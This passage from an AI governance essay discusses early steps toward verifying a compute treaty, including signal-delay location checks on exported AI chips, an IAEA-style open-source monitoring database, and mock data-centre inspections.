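Some of the work needs neither a treaty nor China's permission. For example, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using US export controls to test equipment that a treaty might later need. Location checks based on signal delay would be new to export enforcement, but the technology exists and the paper classes them as non-invasive. If a chip seemed to be in the wrong place, officials would still have to investigate before acting.

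Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years for location checks, but a version for export control could be useful well before then, because most smugglers are less capable than a state. Using it would show how often chips fail to respond even though their owners are following the rules, and how much work it takes to investigate those cases, but not whether a foreign government could copy the chips' keys.

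Outside researchers could start building a record too. Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and considered, among other things, whether a version for monitoring AI could be in use within a year. One of the most promising is a database of public information. The IAEA's database automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. A version for AI could add patents and shipping records for computer hardware. It wouldn't need any government's consent, and its record of past announcements and shipments could later help inspectors spot a false declaration.

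Governments can also practise inspections at their own sites. Milton says that around 1988 to 1990, Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to find out whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. The British or American government could do the same at a data centre. The exercise would take a few months, and officials would learn before negotiations which records they could safely show.
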